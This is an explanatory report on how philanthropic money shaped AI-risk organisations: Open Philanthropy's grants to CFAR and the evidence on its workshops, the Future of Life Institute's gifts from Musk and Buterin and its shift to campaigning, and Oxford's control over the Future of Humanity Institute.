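When it explained the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy said it was interested in the workshops mainly because it believed they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It valued better thinking chiefly as a way to lead people to better careers. CFAR particularly wanted to bring more people into work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy shared that goal.

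Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected, and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It also worried that the workshops might mostly attract people with no background in machine learning. But CFAR was short of money after a poor fundraiser in the winter of 2015, and its staff believed that more funding would help them fix its weaknesses. Open Philanthropy therefore put about 70% of the grant, or $720,000 over two years, towards organisational improvements such as higher salaries, an executive assistant, an operations employee and outside accountants. Only $100,000 was for workshop scholarships.

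The evidence that CFAR could recruit was anecdotal. Open Philanthropy cited the workshops' role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, and a 2015 summer programme, run by CFAR and paid for by MIRI, that seemed to have found MIRI some researchers. The value of such recruits also depended on the value of MIRI's work, so Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about MIRI added to its uncertainty about CFAR. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that the recruits might be quite valuable. After finishing its review of MIRI, it valued them substantially lower, although it was still very unsure.

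CFAR had proposed milestones that Open Philanthropy planned to use in deciding whether to renew its funding. They included better accounts, regular reports to supporters and published figures on how many alumni had changed their plans. By January 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018), CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. Open Philanthropy renewed its support and set CFAR the harder test of providing adequate evidence that its programmes had improved people's careers.

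In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR an exit grant of $375,000, meant to cover about a year of operations. It did not say whether CFAR had failed the 2018 test. Workshops stopped around the same time, but the loss of the funder is only one possible cause. The pandemic also made it impossible to put 40 people in a house, and Salamon had come to doubt how she had been running the organisation.

### Summer schools for gifted teenagers

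Open Philanthropy kept funding programs for teenagers after it stopped funding those for adults. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a summer school near San Francisco for mathematically gifted high-school students, which CFAR had helped run for three years by 2016. The 2016 grant included $120,000 for a European version. This was an eight-day course with ten instructors and roughly 20 students, so the grant came to about $6,000 a student. Attendance was free, and students who needed help with travel costs could get it. The larger European grant followed in May 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Including the $120,000, the summer schools received $2,024,000, or 47% of everything Open Philanthropy gave through CFAR.

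Open Philanthropy lists these grants under building capacity for work on global catastrophic risks, so it evidently hoped to do more than train good mathematicians. Its late-2020 survey of people in the field gave it some reason to start young. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, but on average they thought 16 would have been best for them. Many wished they had known about these ideas before choosing what to study at university. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that people may remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were. The survey also covered only people who had ended up sympathetic, so it would have missed a teenager who attended such a school and found it off-putting.

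### Did the workshops change how people think?

The most careful attempt to measure the workshops' effects was CFAR's own *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), which compared people's survey answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse.

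Keys expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differed before the workshop. A gain of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Happiness rose by 0.19, conscientiousness by 0.24 and satisfaction with work by 0.36. Participants said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. There was no significant change in income, hours worked or the number of useful conversations people had about their own faults and plans.

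Participants also showed no significant change in cognitive biases. In one question, they were told that Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, who is looking at George, who is unmarried, and were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say they cannot tell. Before the workshop 34% of participants answered correctly, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keys had given each question to half the sample before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, to prevent practice effects, but this left too few answers to detect a modest improvement. For three other biases, participants showed no significant error even before the workshop. The result is therefore closer to a failed measurement than to evidence that the workshops did not improve reasoning.

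Keys discusses weaknesses in the positive results too. The study had no control group, since that would have meant keeping people who wanted to attend away for a year, so participants might have improved anyway. But those who answered after 15 months had not improved more than those who answered after six, which makes steady growth with age an unlikely explanation. The missing 31% also did not seem to matter much, since people who needed several reminders reported gains similar to most of the others.

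The reliance on self-report is a harder problem. The two largest gains were in how well people approached projects (0.45) and whether their emotions helped them reach their goals (0.41). Keys warned that these were the very questions for which a workshop teaches people the good answer. Someone who has just learned to plan for obstacles knows it is embarrassing to say they "almost never" do. A small randomised trial in 2012 also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they can solve problems, so the workshops probably have a real effect on how participants feel about their lives, though it seems to be modest.

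### Did they change careers?

Open Philanthropy had not asked about any of this. In May 2016 CFAR's staff began counting alumni whom they expected to do more good in the world because of CFAR. Alumni qualified if they were on a high-impact path substantially better than their old one and CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Donors had to have given $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income. CFAR (2017) reported that 159 of its 894 alumni (18%) qualified.

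The staff made these judgments themselves, mostly from survey answers, and roughly half the alumni had not replied. The 159 included 15 people who had worked at or with MIRI and 19 who had worked with other organisations in effective altruism or AI. Another 28 had taken steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet. Thirteen qualified through their work with CFAR or its summer schools, so counting them as evidence of CFAR's value is rather circular.

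CFAR then asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and profiled 22. It left out five because CFAR seemed to have made little difference to them, a sign that the staff were trying to be honest. All 12 of the profiled alumni who worked on AI safety had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and eight already had a major interest in it. The workshops seem to have helped people who were already leaning towards this work to commit to it or start sooner, and the profiles contain little sign that they drew in people new to the subject. CFAR also acknowledged that its method would miss anyone the organisation had drawn away from more valuable work.

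Individual alumni's accounts fit this picture. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) reports alumni's guesses about what they would have done without CFAR. Jessica Taylor thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%. If he was right, CFAR deserves roughly half the credit for his hiring. Both had left MIRI by July 2017. Scott Garrabrant's case is stronger evidence of CFAR's impact. He attended the 2015 summer programme, rushed through the rest of his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI about half a year earlier than he otherwise would have. He was then mainly responsible for logical induction, the result that persuaded Open Philanthropy to give MIRI much more money.

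Open Philanthropy's survey is better evidence on this question because CFAR did not choose the respondents. Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel invited people whom they or their advisers expected to do a lot of good, mostly in work intended to benefit the long-term future. The 217 who replied spent about three hours each on the survey. They first listed the four factors in their lives that had most increased the good they could be expected to do, and only later rated 34 organisations, writings and forums from a list.

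Fewer than 8% of respondents named CFAR among their four factors, but it still ranked fourth among the specific people, organisations, writings and forums named, because the answers were scattered and included things like supportive parents. CFAR did less well on other measures. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose put it in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong, behind influences such as the career adviser 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's writings. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for groups and writings associated with the rationality community than for others, although some of these still had a high net impact.

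The survey had its own biases. CFAR's leaders were among those who advised on its design, and respondents knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached. Open Philanthropy split the credit for joint CFAR and MIRI programmes equally between the two organisations, as Salamon had recommended. The rankings did not account for cost. Most importantly, the survey reached people who had stayed in the field, so it would have missed anyone a workshop had driven away.

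The evidence suggests that CFAR did recruit people for AI safety, mainly those who were already interested. A few million dollars might be cheap for a funder who valued each recruit as highly as Open Philanthropy did. But nobody established how many of them would have entered the field without CFAR.

### What recruitment did to the workshops

In December 2016 CFAR gave up its official neutrality between causes and made AI safety an explicit part of its mission. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a post from that month, listed students in effective altruism among the people CFAR hoped to serve, along with "rationality geeks" who wanted to make thinking work in fields as confusing as AI safety. One regular donor planned to stop giving, arguing that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to teach only methods of reasoning that supported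 the worry.

Nine years later, Salamon similarly wrote that a large majority of donations to CFAR in 2012–2020 came from people who cared about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. Workshop fees also depended partly on this reputation. Many participants were effective altruists who minded the $3,900 less because they thought of it as spending on doing good.

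Salamon was frightened about AI throughout those years, and she went to workshops partly to make progress on that problem. She was most interested in participants who were good at mathematics or computing and thought in ways MIRI would like, and in those who might donate or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to care much about people with unfamiliar skills who might have taught the staff something. She believes that she and other leaders gave the alumni community the same narrow idea of who was impressive.

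Salamon does not blame the donors for this. She had made AI risk her life's work before CFAR existed, and the donors picked an organisation that already shared their goals. Their money probably did make the habit harder to break, because CFAR would have lost most of its donations and some of its customers if it had stopped recruiting. Open Philanthropy's decision in 2018 to judge the centre on careers must have strengthened the incentive.

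CFAR's dependence on its reputation also affected what it told outsiders. Salamon used to feel she had to present CFAR as run in the most rational or efficient way possible. When someone publicly proposed a better plan, she thought she had to adopt it, refute it or make sure such people knew less next time. She needed to keep up the morale of her staff, who often worked more than 60 hours a week, and she believed many of them would lose heart if even a few vocal critics said they were doing it wrong.

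### A dispute about duty of care

Duncan Sabien, who left CFAR in 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of his time there, has said he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending its workshops. He was commenting on Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), which announced that workshops would restart. Participants at an isolated retreat reconsider their goals and habits among instructors of higher status, which leaves them vulnerable. Sabien said he had directly observed that some staff did not reliably put participants' interests first. These staff had various agendas, often unstated, and might try to manoeuvre a participant who seemed useful. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants.

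Salamon denied that this described her conduct or her colleagues'. "I did and do feel a duty of care," she wrote, adding that when she hoped to recruit a participant for AI safety, she had generally told them so. She admitted to a mistake in how she had shaped the group's beliefs and culture, but not to mistreating individuals.

Another person who had worked with her defended the workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran for computer scientists. These were part of MIRI's hiring process, as stated on the website, and most or all participants had a technical interview before they came. About a quarter of the programme was Circling, a group practice in which people talk about their feelings towards one another in the moment. This colleague admitted that it could feel callous to have deep personal conversations with someone for days and then quickly decide in a staff meeting to reject them, but knew of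 no participant whom the staff had exploited or treated badly.

This reply is persuasive about those workshops, but Sabien was also complaining about ordinary workshops, and he said explicitly that the agendas were not all about AI. Disclosure also has limits. Another commenter pointed out that people who declare a conflict of interest are usually no less biased afterwards, although others trust them more. Participants who know that the listener is also assessing them have good reason to be less candid, which spoils an exercise that depends on candour.

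Sabien described no specific incidents, and said that constraints he disliked prevented him from being clearer. Without specific incidents, outsiders can't tell whether he saw serious misconduct or behaviour that others would consider harmless, and CFAR has no specific accusation to answer. Satisfied alumni also can't refute his claim, since he expected most people to be satisfied. Readers of the discussion were almost evenly split.

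Salamon reported that, among about 1,800 people who had attended a long event, she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during it or soon afterwards. One of them had used cannabis they got from another participant. She also knew of one episode in someone CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether workshops raise the risk, and she may not have heard of every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or consult a psychiatrist first.

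### Starting again without the recruitment money

CFAR spent about five years in what Salamon calls hibernation, apart from a few programmes such as four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. In November 2025 it held its first standard workshop since the hibernation began. About two-thirds of the material is old. The rest is meant to help participants take more charge of their own habits and depend less on instructors. All the instructors are part-time, so that none of them relies on CFAR for a living. CFAR now charges participants $2,000 to $5,000, depending on their income.

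Salamon says the new CFAR does not aim to recruit people for AI safety or persuade anyone about AI policy. She has also stopped telling effective altruists that a workshop will make them better at doing good. She is wary of donors who want a proven way to save lives with their money, and would prefer donors who have benefited from CFAR themselves or just want it to exist. CFAR still invites larger donors to suggest projects, such as workshops in a particular city.

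The first money for the restart came from few sources. CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the second quarter of 2025 and $166,000 from a private donor in the third. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, cares most about AI risk and attended a CFAR workshop in 2013. So CFAR had moved away from its old sales pitch more than from its old donors.

In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months. Salamon set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000, and the appeal fell short. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. She had hoped to hold about four workshops in 2026 at a total loss of around $130,600, but after the fundraiser CFAR reported one near Austin in January and planned the next for September.

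CFAR's administration, curriculum work and expected losses on workshops and the venue came to between $248,000 and $278,000 for 2026, about half of what Open Philanthropy alone used to give it in a year. Salamon thinks participants should eventually pay for more of the workshops themselves, which would be a better test of whether the workshops are any good. It would be a fairer test than the old fees because people would be paying for what the workshop did for them.

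CFAR's main reserve is its house in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast. Salamon expected it to cost about $285,000 in 2026, mostly for the mortgage, upkeep and taxes, and to earn about $200,000 from other groups. After allowing for what CFAR saves by holding its own events there, she put the net cost at $20,000 to $50,000. Selling the house would pay for a few years of operations at the current budget, but the staff do not want to sell it.

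Salamon says she will close CFAR rather than return to the old approach if the new one cannot cover its costs. That promise is easier to keep because staff are part-time, so no one would lose their whole income. But the house would let CFAR continue for years after donors lost interest, and Salamon has said CFAR probably would. She would stop if participants regretted the time they had spent.

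## The Future of Life Institute: large gifts from Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin

In 2014, its first year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised about $200,000 and spent $22,000. Volunteers ran it, including two of its founders, Jaan Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. CFAR's workshops played some part in its founding. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI reliable and beneficial. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it.

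Elon Musk then gave $10 million because, he said, leading researchers were saying that AI safety mattered and "I agree with them" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money was for technical research, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised.

### The 2015 competition

FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's gift in an open competition, for projects by individuals or small teams and for new centres on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants entered. AI experts reviewed the first round, FLI asked the best applicants for second proposals, and a panel met in late June and picked 37 projects to share about $7 million over up to three years. One winner was a MIRI researcher working on superintelligent systems. Others studied how AI could explain its decisions, how people could keep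 control of autonomous weapons, and how AI would affect the economy.

The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff had read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. Musk's terms also made it hard to fund many short projects, because FLI had to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A three-year, $300,000 project would take $100,000 from each year's allowance, but a one-year project of the same size would take it all from the first. Too many short projects would use up the first year's money while the third year's sat unused. Open Philanthropy's grant paid for short projects, and its staff also got many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

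Open Philanthropy cared about the competition itself as well as the extra projects. The competition was the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academics working on AI safety, and the staff did not want good researchers to be discouraged. They were pleased with the panel's choices but less happy that FLI had overestimated how many first-round proposals were strong. FLI was a partner in the project but was also asking Open Philanthropy for money, so it had a reason to make the applications sound good.

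The budget rules of FLI's grant competition may have unintentionally steered the first big round of AI safety grants away from deep learning, which is now central to AI. FLI capped overheads at 15% and told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few winners worked on deep learning.

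The people involved also knew one another well. Daniel Dewey, who later assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy, helped FLI run the competition while working at an Oxford institute. He was a friend and former colleague of a staff member who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which would have been hard to avoid in such a small field.

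### A billion dollars in dog coins

Buterin's gift came from unsolicited coins of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Fortune (2021) reported that Shiba Inu's anonymous founder claimed to have given him half of all the coins in August 2020. Buterin believed the creators wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply.

By spring 2021 the coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the price collapsed. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He split the remaining coins between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for fighting COVID-19 in India.

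FLI's half was nominally worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits. That figure is the market price multiplied by the number of coins, and selling that many drives the price down. Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million. It got roughly $500 million, according to a 2026 post by Buterin described in CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* (2026).

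FLI's tax filings are consistent with his figure. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects them, lists contributions of $670.5 million in 2021 and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from the coins, FLI kept about four-fifths of their nominal value. It ended 2021 with $537.1 million and lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022.

Donors had given FLI $13.5 million in its first seven years, so Buterin's gift was about 50 times everything it had received before. FLI paid no salaries in 2020.

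Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls the gift "unconditional" and states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in decisions. He did have expectations, however, after FLI showed him a roadmap before he gave that covered all the major existential risks, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning.

### Where the money went

FLI first used Buterin's gift as it had used Musk's, to fund grants. In 2021 it announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme that included fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students in AI safety. When FLI named the first fellows, Buterin thanked the Shiba Inu community for making the fellowships possible, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022).

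Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* lists $372.7 million in grants in 2022, and FLI's net assets fell to $11.6 million that year. Much of the grant money presumably went, directly or through another sister charity, to the Lightcone Foundation, a new charity that is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure. The foundation received $162.6 million from related organisations in 2022. Its tax filing, which the data site Siviq reproduces, names Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark as its four directors, all of whom were also on FLI's board.

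Some of the money has since come back to FLI. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 report $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, more than 99% of FLI's income. All other donors together gave $36,821. FLI describes itself as continually trying to diversify its funding, but it depends on the Lightcone Foundation more heavily than MIRI or CFAR ever depended on Open Philanthropy. Unlike MIRI and CFAR, FLI has leaders who help to run its main funder.

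FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, which usually means a fund that pays out its investment returns and lasts indefinitely. At a 5% return, a fund would need about $900 million to pay out $45 million a year, which is more than the nominal value of the whole gift. Unless 2025 was an exceptional year, FLI and its sister charities are probably spending the money down.

FLI also joined Tallinn as a funder in a grant round in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). It gave $1,548,000, almost 90% of which went to three policy groups: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($769,000), The Future Society ($365,000) and the Oxford China Policy Lab ($252,000). The rest went to AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. Tallinn separately gave $1 million to Tegmark's research group at MIT.

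### From research grants to campaigns

FLI has always done more than fund research. It began with an open letter, and over the years it paid for videos about nuclear war and autonomous weapons. Campaigning has since become a much bigger part of its work. The figures below come from FLI's 2025 accounts and its *Audited Financial Statements* for the two years before.

| Year | Total spending | Grants to other charities | Marketing and communications |
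|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16.3m | $9.2m | $1.0m |
| 2024 | $17.4m | $7.3m | $1.9m |
| 2025 | $46.2m | $26.7m | $5.8m |

Marketing spending grew sixfold in two years. Grants nearly tripled and are still the largest item, so FLI added campaigns without cutting back its grantmaking. The table may understate the shift toward advocacy, since it counts money given to advocacy groups as grants.

The campaigns have also reached well beyond the AI researchers who signed the first letter. In October 2025 FLI published a statement against building superintelligence before it is safe. The Decoder lists Prince Harry, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. FLI also brought about 90 leaders from the political left and right to a private meeting in New Orleans, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. According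 to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), a campaign called Protect What's Human grew out of the meeting, with $8 million of advertising and a declaration signed by more than 700 public figures.

In March 2026, Buterin publicly objected to what he called FLI's "internal pivot" to cultural and political action, which he said was quite different from its original approach. He wrote that he had raised his concerns with FLI several times. As he understood FLI's reasoning, AI was advancing so fast that someone had to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets.

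Buterin's main example was biological weapons. FLI wanted developers to build AI models and DNA-synthesis machines that refuse dangerous requests. Buterin called this "very fragile", because users can trick a model into answering or retrain it. He feared that people who rely on such refusals would next want to ban open-source AI and end up helping one supposedly good company dominate the world. He also expected governments to exempt their own security agencies from any rules, although those agencies are often a source of the danger.

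Buterin is right that refusals are weak protection once anyone can download and retrain a model. The later steps of his argument are less convincing. FLI takes no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and in 2023 it asked all the leading laboratories to stop at once, which does not look like an attempt to help one of them win. Buterin himself praised the declaration for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and he approved of FLI's research on preventing concentrations of power.

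Buterin's complaint shows how little a donor can do after an endowment-sized gift. Open Philanthropy could reconsider its support for MIRI and CFAR whenever a grant ran out. If Buterin had been paying FLI $45 million a year, he could have threatened to stop too, but he had already given the money and could only complain in a post.

Because of this independence, FLI can afford to refuse money from the AI company that Musk, its first big donor, now owns. A group that had to renew its grants every year might have found this much harder. But FLI's leaders also don't have to persuade any outsider that their campaigns work, whereas CFAR had to produce some evidence about its workshops.

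### Did the pause letter serve its donors?

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the month, including Musk. Critics suspected Musk wanted to slow his competitors. Reuters at first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, then corrected this to "a major" donor.

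The suspicion had some basis, because Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and a newcomer would have gained from a pause that held back only the leading companies. Tegmark replied that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter.

The accounts are also evidence against the charge. Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and the Swedish magazine Expo mentions another $4 million from his foundation, which together make up about 2% of what donors had given FLI by the end of 2022. FLI did not need his money by then, and Buterin, who had given nearly all the rest, later complained about its political campaigns. Tallinn is more likely to be a donor with influence, since he favours limits on the speed of AI development and has a vote on FLI's board. But he helped to found FLI, so he did not need to donate to win its agreement.

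Other critics objected to the letter's content. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, argued that it warned about imaginary "powerful digital minds" when companies were already exploiting people and concentrating power. In Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Tegmark answered that citing someone implies only that they endorse that sentence. That is a fair account of citation, although readers of a petition could easily mistake a citation for support. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use.

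### The Swedish grant

FLI had a more damaging dispute two months earlier, over its grantmaking. In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter promising $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish news site, were setting up. Expo, which investigates the far right, revealed the promise on 13 January 2023. It reported that the site's editor-in-chief had questioned the Holocaust in a 2020 editorial, and that in 2022 another editor had urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi group.

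When Expo first asked about the grant in December, Tegmark replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." Expo sent him the signed letter, and he stopped answering. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day the magazine first wrote.

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) gives its account of the case. FLI vets a proposal and, if it approves, tells the applicant that it intends to pay. It then investigates further before offering a binding contract and sending the money. In this case, it had written the letter stating its intention at the applicant's request. Its later investigation found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI rejected the proposal in November, before any journalist asked about it, and never paid anything.

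The timing supports FLI's claim that it did not drop the grant because of the press. But in September the editor had already cited the promised grant to Swedish officials who doubted that the foundation had enough money to be viable. The officials replied that they could not take into account money that FLI had not yet granted.

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet. FLI replied that the site had never paid him and that the proposal included no money for him. That does not establish whether he helped bring the proposal to FLI, which Shapiro declined to discuss with Expo.

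FLI blamed its poor initial vetting partly on the site, which it said played down its extremism, and partly on the careless use of such labels in public debate. These excuses are weak, because the site's own editor had written the editorial. A likelier explanation is that FLI had grown too fast. It had gone from having no paid staff to giving away millions of dollars within two years, and Tegmark was one of only three people on its grants team.

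FLI promised to look into an organisation's staff and history earlier, before a proposal advances, unless it already knows the applicant well or the applicant is something like a major university. It also promised more internal review and, in some cases, outside review.

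## Existential-risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge: donor money inside universities

At the Future of Life Institute, the people who ran the charity also decided how to spend its money. At a university institute, the donor pays, but the university employs the staff, holds the funds and approves appointments. Under this arrangement, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, although the institute had a rich and willing funder. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is still open and hiring.

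### FHI's early funders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. That year James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough's history *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published by a magazine that Coefficient Giving funds, a small part of the gift was enough to pay a few researchers for three years.

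The Oxford school that Martin endowed provided 60% of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) funding up to 2016, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). The reinsurance company Amlin provided 20%, and private donors provided the other 20%. These shares seem to leave out academic grants, because FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes academic grants as the bulk of an income of about £1 million a year.

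The early funders influenced FHI's research. FHI owed the EU results on enhancement and tried to protect time for its own questions. Someone at the institute complained that, without enough unrestricted money, it had to pursue academic grants and do less relevant work. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together. FHI worked on this for several years and produced a scoring system for such risks, then handed the work to another Oxford group. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, found the project useful but not a natural fit.

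FHI was interested in AI before the large donations for AI safety. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. FHI received money from Elon Musk only in 2015, when its researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's competition.

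Nine years later, the Oxford Times still identified FHI with Musk in its headline *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, although Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute more than 11 times as much.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves so it could offer jobs before knowing whether its next grant application had succeeded. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, particularly admired Bostrom and hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output.

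Open Philanthropy also had doubts about how much good more money would do. Much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose research already had funding and who gave junior researchers little guidance. FHI also had limited policy experience and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy did not list FHI's relations with its faculty as a concern, but they turned out to matter more than any of the doubts it did list.

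Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy made FHI a much larger award of up to £13,428,434 over three years, about three times what the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given it before 2017. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million at the start and reserved the rest for recruiting staff. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the award the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

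Sandberg remembers this funding as unrestricted, but that description fits the 2017 grant better. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* states that the 2018 money was for AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. Much of it was for the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two-year posts. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led the programme, so the scholars did not have to depend on Bostrom for guidance.

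Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks (2018) | $12,250,810 |
| Early-career research programmes (2021) | $3,121,861 |
| General support (2017) | $1,995,425 |
| Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| Doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| Administration | $400,000 |
| Biosecurity (2016) | $115,652 |
| Survey of economists | $30,000 |
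| **Total** | **$20,439,235** |

The 2018 figure is the amount Open Philanthropy had committed by early 2021, roughly 70% of the maximum at the exchange rates of the time. The rest depended on successful hiring, which Oxford controlled. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant stayed unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed freezes.

### Who controlled hiring, pay and spending

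FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and its staff were university employees on Oxford's pay scales. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from fields other than philosophy. He also says that the demand that candidates have conventional academic careers blocked some people from under-represented groups.

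Within these limits Bostrom had a lot of freedom. Researchers had no teaching duties and faced less and less pressure to publish in the usual journals. Because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that the institute would disappear within a few years if renewals stopped.

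The faculty also handled FHI's money. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could spend it. During the pandemic, FHI's Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world. Ough reports that a philanthropic funder offered money for the expansion, which never happened because accepting the money through the university proved too difficult. Part of the difficulty was that Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

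### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 FHI lost the power to hire or raise money freely, though staff could sometimes negotiate exceptions. Sandberg attributes the restrictions to the faculty, while Ough attributes them to the university and dates the hiring freeze to late that year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded another $3.1 million for early-career programmes, but FHI still could not recruit new scholars. Good Ventures notes that a committee set the size of the award, as one had for MIRI's later grants.

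FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the approach was badly received. Open Philanthropy also funded support for FHI outside the faculty's control. It gave Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, $400,000 for FHI's administration and £1.5 million for offices that FHI shared with other organisations. These grants could not restore FHI's power to appoint university researchers.

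The Governance of AI Program, which had become FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set FHI back by about a year. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

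In a 1996 email, Bostrom used a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023 he learned that a critic was about to publish the email, and he published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. Staff who asked about the institute's future were told that this was a matter for the director, but the university had forbidden him to contact them. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

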